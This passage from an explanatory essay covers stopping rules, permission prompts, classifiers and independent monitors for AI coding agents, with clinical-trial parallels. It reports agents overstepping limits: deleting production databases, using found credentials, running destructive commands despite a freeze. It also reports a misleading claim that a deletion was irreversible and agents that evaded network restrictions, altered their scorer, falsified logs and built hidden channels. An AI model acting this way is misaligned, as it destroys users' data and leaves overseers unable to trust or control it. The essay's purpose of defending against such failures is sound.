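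The researchers also worked out what a cap would do without reminders. They went back to the unlimited runs and counted every success that took longer than the cap as a failure.

| Model | Cap (percentile) | Solved without a cap | Solved with cap and reminders | Solved with cap, no reminders | Change in cost with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25th | 75% | 60% | 24% | −47% |
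| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50th | 75% | 63% | 46% | −34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75th | 75% | 71% | 63% | −24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25th | 63% | 26% | 20% | −87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50th | 63% | 52% | 39% | −80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75th | 63% | 65% | 54% | −68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25th | 62% | 49% | 24% | −63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50th | 62% | 57% | 40% | −49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75th | 62% | 57% | 54% | −38% |

Reminders help largely because the agent hands in a patch before the budget runs out. With the 75th-percentile cap, Claude Sonnet 4 left no patch on 3 tasks with reminders, compared with 25 without them. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that its agents also tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing until the scaffold began to show them how many commands they had used. A scaffold can also submit whatever patch exists when the agent reaches the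 cap.

Gemini solved two more tasks out of 100 with the 75th-percentile cap than without a cap. Gao and Peng suggest that moderate pressure made it more focused, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

Of the 25 unlimited Claude runs that went past the 75th percentile, 12 succeeded (48%), compared with 84% of the shorter ones. Among the long runs for the other models, 9 of 25 succeeded for Gemini and 8 of 24 for GPT-4.1. A long run is therefore more likely to fail, but a cap at the 75th percentile still ends many runs that would have succeeded.

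Long runs account for much of the cost because the model rereads the conversation at every step. The 75th-percentile cap reduced Gemini's steps by 28% but its input tokens by 65%. In *TurnCost* (2026), the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost. A step cap is therefore a fair substitute for a spending limit, as long as the agent spends money only on tokens.

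Teams that limit both turns and cost should check which limit ends their runs. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which agents improve competing programs, allowed 30 turns and $1 for each round of editing. Agents almost never reached the cost limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

### Caps that extend on demand

Gao and Peng also tried a cap that the scaffold could extend once. An agent started with the 50th-percentile limit and, if it ran out of steps before finishing, received enough extra steps to reach the 75th. This cost 12–24% less than a fixed cap at the 75th percentile, and the agents solved about as many tasks (70, 64 and 59 out of 100 for the three models, against 71, 65 and 57 with the fixed cap).

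They attribute the saving to giving extra steps only to the tasks that need them. This can't be the main reason, because a fixed cap doesn't make an easy task use all its steps, and both versions allow the same maximum. The versions differ in how many remaining steps the agent sees. Apart from chance, the saving probably comes from agents working to a nearer deadline, much as the question-answering agents timed their answers to the stated budget.

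If so, a team could get a similar saving by telling the agent a lower limit than the scaffold enforces. The stated limit encourages the agent to finish, and the scaffold ends the run at the higher limit if it doesn't.

### Setting a cap from past runs

Gao and Peng recommend a cap at about the 75th percentile of the lengths of all runs. It is better to base the cap on successful runs alone, because this shows what share of successes the team would lose. For Claude Sonnet 4, the 75th percentile of all runs was the 84th percentile of successful runs, so without reminders the cap would have lost 16% of the successes.

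The cap needs the same safety margin as any other stopping rule that a team tests on past runs. If a team has 100 successful runs on different tasks and wants to be 95% sure of losing no more than 10% of future successes, it can set the cap at the length of the fifth-longest run, so that only four runs exceed it.

With reminders, the 75th-percentile cap saved $138 over Claude's 100 tasks, but Claude solved four fewer. That is a saving of about $35 per lost task, so the cap is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than that. The figure is rough because the four-task difference could be partly due to chance.

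The cap must be based on past runs that were not tightly capped themselves. If a team caps runs at the 95th percentile of the length of successful runs, none of its later successes can be longer. If it then recalculates the 95th percentile from those later successes, the new cap keeps only 90% of the original successes, and a third round keeps 86%. To avoid this, the team can let a random sample of runs continue to a much higher limit and use only those to set the next cap.

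One cap may also be wrong for a mixture of tasks. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), researchers gave an agent differently worded instructions for five bugs and initially limited each run to 60 turns. The cap cut off 112 runs, disproportionately those with sparse instructions, even though the median run took between 12 and 38 turns, depending on the bug. Of those 112 runs, 108 finished when rerun with a limit of 120 turns. A team whose requests vary this much should set separate caps for short, vague requests and for detailed ones.

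Gao and Peng set their caps using the same 100 tasks they tested them on, so the caps fit those tasks better than they would fit new ones. *EET* (2026), which uses their extendable cap for comparison, took the limits from a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. That is closer to a team's situation, because a team always applies its cap to new work. The team also needs to recalculate the cap when it changes models, because run lengths vary so much between them.

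When a run reaches its cap, the scaffold should save the session so that a person can extend it. A false stop then causes a delay and takes some of that person's attention, but the work isn't lost.

Past runs are a poor guide for setting an external budget. One runaway run can cost more than thousands of ordinary runs combined, and a team's past runs may not include one. The team should therefore limit spending and cloud resources to an amount it can afford to lose in a single run.

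## Stopping because of harm

An agent can delete a company's database with one command that costs less than a cent. At that moment, the run may have used few steps, with tests passing and no repeated errors, so rules about success, futility and budgets would not end it.

### How harm differs from failure

A run causes harm if it damages something the user never agreed to risk, such as customer data, a live service or a colleague's work. Most benchmark runs that fail at their task hurt nobody, because the researchers discard the patch. An agent can also cause harm while succeeding at its task. The agent in Gray Swan's test, for example, freed space in a build cache by deleting another team's file. A monitor that predicts task failure could give such a run an excellent score.

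The two possible errors also have very different costs. If a scaffold pauses a harmless action, someone loses a few minutes. If it allows a harmful one, the loss can be permanent. Let p be the chance that an action will do damage, L the size of the loss and c the cost of stopping to ask. Asking pays when

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

Suppose an interruption costs $5 of someone's time. If the action could destroy data worth $50,000, the scaffold should ask even when the chance of damage is only 1 in 10,000. If the team can undo the action for $200, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of damage is above 1 in 40. A futility rule should require a much higher probability of failure before stopping the run. In the earlier example of a task worth $20 that would cost another $3 to finish, the run should continue until failure is at least 85% likely.

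Stopping the run after damage has happened can prevent more of it and make recovery easier. When an action is about to cause damage, the agent should hold back that action, but it can often continue the run without it.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats well, and doctors were already prescribing them, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test whether those two drugs and a third, moricizine, did so.

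*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman) describes how strongly the trial's design reflected the expectation that the drugs would help. The investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs, and only those whose extra heartbeats fell by at least 80% could enter the main comparison. The original statistical test was one-sided, so it could detect only benefit.

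In March 1987, before the first patient enrolled, the trial's monitoring board halved the allowed false-positive rate for benefit to 2.5% and added a boundary for harm at the same level. The board called the harm boundary advisory because it didn't want to be bound by a threshold when responding to a bad trend.

In September 1988 the board saw its first results, labelled only Drug X and Drug Y. Three of the 576 patients on one had died suddenly, as had 19 of the 571 on the other. The board didn't ask which was the placebo. Because it had seen only about 5% of the expected deaths and the trial was meant to study long-term use, the board planned to meet again in six months.

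When deaths are rare and the groups are about equal, the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their sum gives a rough test statistic. Here that is 16/√22, or 3.4 standard errors, and DeMets and Friedman report that it would have crossed the harm boundary. But the clinics hadn't yet reported all their deaths. With the missing deaths included, the counts were 10 and 22, a difference of 2.1 standard errors, which would not have crossed it.

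The gap kept growing. The board learned which group was which during a conference call in March 1989, and asked the trial's staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths. By its meeting on 16 and 17 April the harm boundary had been crossed, and the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for those two drugs:

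| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Yet the drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the measure doctors relied on, in every patient in the comparison. A coding agent's passing tests can mislead in the same way if nobody also checks what happened to the systems around the code.

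The board let the moricizine comparison continue because there had been few deaths and the early trend slightly favoured the drug. It also recommended comparing moricizine with a placebo during the first two weeks of treatment, a period when everyone had previously been given an active drug. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine in those two weeks and 3 on placebo. The chance that the main trial would show a benefit had also fallen below 10%, and the board recommended ending the trial.

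### Requiring less evidence for harm

CAST's first harm boundary was symmetric, so the board required equally strong evidence of harm and of benefit. An asymmetric design requires less evidence of harm. *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical-Trials* (DeMets and Ware, 1982) proposes combining O'Brien and Fleming's strict early boundary for benefit with a lower bar for stopping when the treatment looks ineffective or harmful.

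The choice of stopping boundary matters most early in a trial. CAST stopped with about 15% of the expected events, when the difference between placebo and the two drugs, encainide and flecainide, was roughly 3.7 standard errors. Stopping at a first look at that point would require a difference of about 5.7 standard errors under the O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function, but only about 2.5 under the Pocock-type one. If the board had used the O'Brien-Fleming-type function for harm and followed it strictly, patients would have continued taking the drugs.

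An asymmetric design can use the O'Brien-Fleming column from the earlier table for benefit and the Pocock column for harm. At the second of five looks, the trial would then continue if the result were 2.5 standard errors in the treatment's favour, but stop if it were 2.5 standard errors against it. If the treatment works as well as a trial with 90% power assumes, the chance of crossing the harm limit of −2.41 is less than 1 in 10,000 across all five looks.

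The threshold for stopping because of harm can still be too low. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* describes a trial of hormone therapy in which early deaths from heart disease were more common in the treated group, with a p-value of 0.02. The board voted to continue. The trend later reversed, and by the end the relative risk was 0.99. Blood clots in the veins did cross the stopping boundary, but the board had the investigators warn the participants and change the protocol instead of stopping the trial.

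Most of the nine trials in that collection used symmetric boundaries, so asymmetry is optional. Investigators can also set a harm boundary below a separate futility boundary, as *Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring* does with current trial-design software. The paper also describes the method's limits, with an example of what such a boundary can and can't establish when deaths are uncommon.

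### Stopping after one event

A boundary based on counts makes sense when some bad events would happen anyway. CAST's designers expected 11% of patients to die suddenly over three years, so one death was almost no evidence against the drugs. A rule that stopped at the first death would have ended the trial whether or not the drugs worked.

A single event is enough reason to stop a run if it hardly ever happens without a serious fault. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve a serious misunderstanding of what the user has permitted, and the agent uses a password nobody gave it in 1 of every 100 such runs but only 1 of every 100,000 others. Seeing the agent use such a password once multiplies the odds of a misunderstanding by 1,000, from 1:99 to about 10:1. The scaffold should then stop the run immediately, even if everything else about it looks normal.

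Good triggers for stopping a coding agent are events that come before the damage, such as an attempt to change a live system during a freeze, use a credential from outside the task, turn off logging, or delete something the agent didn't create. A rule triggered by the loss of a database is of little use because it stops the agent too late to prevent that loss.

Stopping after harm occurs may prevent far less damage with a coding agent than in a clinical trial. CAST's board acted after dozens of deaths, but its decision still protected the remaining patients and the many others whose doctors were prescribing the drugs. A company may have only one production database (the live one its customers depend on), so an agent's first harmful action can cause the entire loss.

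### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an app with a Replit agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The agent also told him that the deletion couldn't be undone, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

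Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin discovered the deletion on the ninth day, and that he had complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data before it happened. A rule that ended the project's access to live data after the first unauthorised change would probably have prevented the loss. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. If the platform had enforced the freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the database, that would probably have prevented the loss too.

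**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) gives an unusually complete account of how he and Claude Code deleted a course platform that held two and a half years of student work. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and records them in a "state file". To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he put a new website in the same setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice to keep them separate.

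Grigorev's state file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began creating duplicates. He noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the operation and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He then copied an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the real course platform. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates individually.

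Grigorev saw the announcement and let the agent continue because he thought the command would remove only the duplicates. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

Here the warning signs were the unexpected list of resources, the replacement of the state file and the word "destroy". A request for approval alone might not have helped, because Grigorev shared the agent's mistaken belief about what the command would delete. He needed to see a list of the affected systems that included the production database. Deletion protection, which he switched on afterwards, would also have blocked the command until someone deliberately turned the protection off.

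**PocketOS, April 2026.** PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to run their businesses. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, a coding tool running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request. The volume held the production database, and Crane says deleting it took nine seconds.

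Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the same main facts. The website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data from its own systems and added the same delay to that interface. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane also confirmed the recovery.

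The agent's search for a token and its deletion request, which contained the command `volumeDelete`, were both visible before the damage. A scaffold that stopped the agent from using credentials it had found itself would have prevented the deletion, as would a token that worked only for web addresses.

### Why accumulated evidence comes too late

In the Replit case, a rule that counted warnings might have worked, because the problems built up over days. But the PocketOS agent went from a routine error to a deleted database with few useful warnings in between, and the deletion was a single request. StopLoss, the failure monitor, checks a run every three steps, but even a monitor that checked after every step would have detected the deletion only after it was complete.

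A stopping rule based on accumulated evidence responds only to what has already happened, so it can't be relied on to prevent an irreversible action, even with more statistical power. The scaffold has to examine such an action after the model proposes it and before the computer carries it out. These stopping rules remain useful for harm that grows gradually, such as runaway spending or a series of small unauthorised changes.

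### Permission prompts

The simplest check is to ask a person for approval, but this works only if the person reads the proposed command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they can say no when the question seems worth their attention.

A high approval rate could simply mean most commands are safe. To test this, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

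The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own databases may be more careful. The decline during a session is more convincing because the environment was artificial throughout.

### Classifiers that block actions

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives most of these decisions to another model, a classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files, search them and edit files inside the project without a check, since the user can review and undo edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

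The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the output of commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first stage either allows or flags each action, and leans towards flagging. A second stage reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

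| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by its own staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions allowed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable by removing most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

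In the later experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. Those commands were chosen to be obvious, and vague permission is harder to judge. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. Auto mode failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went beyond the user's permission (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones (20%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

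One reason is that agents could do damage by editing project files, and the classifier doesn't check those edits. But it also missed 70% of the actions it was supposed to check. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they are probably a better guide than the 89% to cases like PocketOS, where the agent overstepped while trying to fix a real problem.

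### When repeated refusals end the run

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the run. This is a stopping rule for harm based on attempted actions rather than completed damage.

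A rule that stopped at the first block would be safer but would interrupt too many good runs. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a run with 200 such actions has a

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 0.55

chance of at least one false block. The same rate produces an average of 20 false blocks in 5,000 actions, so on very long runs the limit of twenty becomes little more than another step cap. A limit on the rate of blocks would suit those runs better.

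Allowing three tries also has a cost. Suppose that an agent keeps trying to reach the same harmful result by different routes, and that the classifier misses each attempt 17% of the time. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

This again assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. If it tends to make the same judgement about every route, the risk is closer to 17%. A team could reduce the risk by having the agent stop at the first block for the most serious actions, such as deleting production data, and allowing further attempts for the rest. False blocks in such a narrow category should be rare enough to make this practical.

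### How little a clean record proves

A team whose agent has never caused serious damage may conclude that it doesn't need these checks. The rule of three shows how weak that evidence is. If each run has the same chance p of causing damage, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing no damage in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

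(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the true rate of damaging runs could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a team that does 5,000 runs a year would expect 50 damaging ones. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the threshold in the $50,000 loss example, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs.

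A clean run is evidence of safety only if the agent could have done the damage during it. If a team has 1,000 clean runs but the agent could reach the production database in only 30 of them, the upper limit on the chance of damage in a run with that access is about 10%, not 0.3%. Grigorev and Crane could both have had long clean records before an agent came across the wrong state file or token.

Repeated tests of the same situation also provide less evidence than tests of different situations. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attackers hid instructions in material that the agent read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.4% on the attack success rate. But the testers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. If the ten tries at a scenario nearly always have the same result, the test is closer to 72 observations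 and the limit is about 4%. Neither figure covers kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

CAST is a warning here too, because the pilot study before it had found no major toxicity.

### Fewer checks with the same protection

If a person has to approve every risky command, an agent can't work alone overnight. Users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. Better classifiers help, and a team can also arrange the work so that fewer actions need a check.

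A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can delete anything without affecting the real system, so most commands there need no approval. But the agent often needs something from outside, such as a software package or a test server, and each opening takes work to configure and weakens the isolation. Folder boundaries can also be unreliable. Windows junctions, the subject of SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, are links that make one folder lead to another, so checking only the folder named in a command could miss where the deletion will happen.

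Asking is worthwhile less often when an action can be undone, because the ability to undo it lowers L in the formula above. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so a person can cancel one the next morning. Its website also collects changes into a list that the user reviews before any of them take effect, so one careful review can replace dozens of interruptions.

Some harm can't be undone. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If it hadn't, deleting the page later wouldn't have erased any copies people had already made. Anthropic therefore has auto mode's classifier block the agent from sending private data outside, even if the user asks for it.

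An agent can't delete a database if none of the credentials it can reach allow it. Crane and Railway disagree about how easy it would have been to limit credentials this way at PocketOS. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but that the website didn't make the choice obvious. Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025, when its Kiro coding tool reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and interrupted a customer system for 13 hours. The Standard reports that Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. Even by Amazon's account, tighter access would have prevented the interruption.

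These protections need testing before an agent depends on them. Grigorev had daily backups, but they disappeared along with the database. His new system keeps copies that Terraform doesn't control. Every night it restores one into a fresh database and runs a query to confirm the data is readable. He also runs every destructive Terraform command himself.

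## Who decides: independent monitors

Grigorev now runs every destructive command himself, but nobody can supervise each step of an overnight run that way. Some other person or program has to watch the agent and decide when to stop it. In clinical trials, a committee of outsiders does this job. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967 because they didn't expect the people who design and run a trial to be fully objective about its early results.

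### How a data monitoring committee works

FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, appoints and pays the committee's members. They should have no other financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. Most are doctors who know the disease, at least one is a statistician, and a committee for a risky trial may include an ethicist. FDA also advises against choosing people known for strong views about the treatment.

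The members agree to a written charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It states when they will meet, what data they will see, who may attend each session and what they can recommend. They may not redesign the trial after seeing how the arms compare.

The committee often receives its report in two parts. The open part, which the sponsor also gets, covers things like enrolment and dropouts for all the arms combined. The closed part compares results between the arms, and only the committee and the statistician who prepared the analysis see it. The committee therefore knows whether the treatment seems to be working, but the sponsor doesn't. Replacing the arms' names with letters doesn't blind the comparison, so FDA would treat the CAST board's first figures, for Drug X and Drug Y, as unblinded.

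Most meetings end with a recommendation to continue as planned, which can be a single sentence. If the committee wants a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed for the decision. The sponsor then decides whether to follow the advice.

US rules require a committee only for emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent, although FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of death or serious illness. In July 2026, FDA still listed the 2024 guidance as a draft not in effect. The final version will replace the March 2006 guidance.

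ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the E20 guideline on trials that make planned changes as data arrive, is also unfinished. ICH, through which drug regulators agree on common rules, endorsed the draft for consultation in June 2025. In August 2026, the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* still had a request for input.

### The AstraZeneca disagreement

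On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a trial of about 32,000 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. The trial's board, 11 experts appointed by the US National Institutes of Health, had seen newer results. That night it wrote to the company and government officials that the figure was "the most favorable for the study", when more recent and complete data existed.

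The two sides had been arguing for weeks, according to *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post report reprinted by The Nation Thailand. The 79% came from data up to 17 February, and the board had called it "unstable" because many possible cases of illness still needed review. Data up to 16 March gave 75%, and the board warned that 33 unresolved cases could lower this to 69%.

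Early on Tuesday, the government institute involved in the trial made the board's concern public. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance, according to *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap* (Kahn, 2021). BloombergQuint reported that the company's executives were stunned that nobody had contacted them first. On Thursday, the company published the trial's primary analysis, which put effectiveness at 76% (University of Oxford, 2021).

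Both the company and the board had a reasonable case. A cut-off fixed in advance stops a company from choosing a flattering date, but it doesn't justify leading with 79% if the company knows that newer data give a lower figure. i-Base's *US phase 3 results enable FDA review of the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine* criticises the board because its estimate was "so far out". The criticism is unfair, because 69% was the board's worst case and its figure for the newer data was 75%.

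The board could only advise, and when private advice failed, the next step was a public dispute. The dispute led to the fuller analysis within two days, but it also damaged confidence in a vaccine that worked. David DeMets, a statistician who helped develop several of the methods described earlier, had served on such boards for nearly half a century. He called a challenge to a company's news release "very uncommon".

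### The argument for independence

The case for an outside committee rests on three claims: people have a stake in continuing work they started, seeing interim results changes how they do that work, and a judge without a stake makes fewer mistakes. None of these claims applies to a coding agent without changes.

**A stake in continuing.** By the time of an interim look at a trial's results, a drug company has spent years and a lot of money, and psychologists have found that people invest more in a failing plan if they started it themselves. The stake doesn't always favour continuing, since stopping a weak trial saves money. A model has no salary or reputation to protect, and agents often stop too soon, as they did in Zheng and colleagues' research-engineering tasks. If an agent is biased, it is more likely to overrate its own work, which can lead it to stop early or to persist with a bad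 fix.

**Changed conduct.** A doctor who hears that a new drug is doing well in a trial might hesitate to enrol a very sick patient who could get the placebo. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 sources on whether boards should share interim results. Seventy-one opposed it outright, 73 opposed it with exceptions and 18 supported it. But 129 gave only their authors' views, and just six were surveys.

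Even a summary can reveal a trial's results. The review grew out of a heart trial whose funder asked for the conditional power before paying for an extension, and the board refused. Conditional power depends on the interim result, so anyone who knows the other terms can calculate that result. In the earlier example, a funder who knew that the trial was halfway through and that conditional power under the designed effect was 51% could calculate that Z was about 0.5.

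An agent rightly changes what it does after every test result. Hiding checks from it is useful only when those checks will be used to decide whether to accept its work.

An outsider may be less biased but also know less. The FDA warns that too strict a definition of independence would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have usually worked with others in their field. For AI models, researchers have directly measured how much a model's judgment improves when it is separate from what it judges.

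### A new conversation

The easiest way to separate a monitor from an agent is to start a new conversation with the same model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and computer actions for correctness or risk. A model rated the work either in the conversation where it had produced it or in a new conversation, where the same work appeared in a user's message.

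When a model rated patches for SWE-bench problems in a new conversation, it rated a correct patch above a wrong one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the next turn of the conversation where it had written the patch, and to 89% when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for wrong patches. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code when it stayed in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 in the conversation where it had leaked the document.

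Letting the models reason longer didn't reliably help. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch caused little bias, so the bias comes from reviewing the patch in the conversation where the model wrote it, not from being told who wrote it. The bias was much weaker when the work came from another model or a person. A team that tests a self-review prompt on a fixed set of other people's patches will therefore overestimate how well it works on the agent's own.

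The 99% figure is probably too optimistic for long runs. The models wrote each patch in a single action, so their mistakes may have been easier to spot than those of an agent that had already tested its code. A new conversation removes the bias in the agent's favour, but the judge can still be too lenient or, like the fresh copy in Yang and colleagues' experiments, too cautious.

### A different model or maker

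A second model is useful only where it makes different mistakes. If two judges are each wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this overlap on collections of human preferences. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, with an average error correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases if their errors are independent, but in about 4.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.56. In 10,000 cases, the first judge makes 800 mistakes. An independent second judge would catch 736 of them, while a second judge with that correlation would catch about 324.

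Judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found more shared errors between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. Both results could be right, because the earlier study also found that accurate models share more errors, and the leading models are now all accurate.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models that score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may not have been errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed with each other.

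Looking inside the models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes, which try to read a model's judgement from its internal activity, on 15 open models from five families. The probes' errors overlapped at least as much as the errors in the models' written answers, and were harder to detect.

None of these studies had models monitor a coding run, so the overlap there could be larger or smaller. They still suggest that a team gains more from a different kind of evidence than from a third or fourth model's opinion. Running hidden tests on a clean copy of the code provides evidence that reading the patch can't. But if a model wrote those tests from the same bug report, they may contain the agent's misunderstanding, so a person should write or at least check the most important ones.

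### A separate budget and an outside switch

NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation as a test of independence for people who oversee AI companies, and the test also works for programs that monitor coding agents.

Suppose a coding agent starts a subagent to review its patch. The agent writes the reviewer's instructions, chooses what to show it and can ignore its answer. If both share one token budget, like the one OpenAI is developing for Codex, the reviewer can also be unable to run because the agent has already used the tokens. To be independent, the reviewer needs instructions from the team, its own access to the code and a reserved budget.

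A scaffold outside the model also has to be able to stop the run by ending the process, withdrawing the agent's credentials or cutting its network connection.

Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise a UN-mandated panel's account of an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around network restrictions, altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs. They also used a message board to communicate between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI wiped the board, and the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. A monitor therefore needs logs that the agent can't edit, and a way to stop the agent by cutting off its access instead of disabling a single tool.

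Someone also has to have the job of reading the logs. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

### Keeping the checks hidden

Hiding the monitor's tests, scores and stopping threshold from the agent is like running a double-blind trial, where neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. An agent that can see this information can edit its code until it passes, whether or not the bug is fixed. The agents that altered OpenAI's scoring program went further and changed the check itself.

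The parallel is imperfect because doctors can run a trial to the end without learning anything about the results, while an agent needs feedback to fix its mistakes. A team can let the agent run some tests freely and reserve others for the monitor. After the monitor reports a failure on a hidden test to the agent, that test can guide further work, but the team needs a new hidden test for the final decision.

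The division between open and closed reports is also useful here. The agent can know how much money it has spent, how much time it has left, and which files it has changed. The results of the hidden tests go to the monitor and the person responsible for the run.

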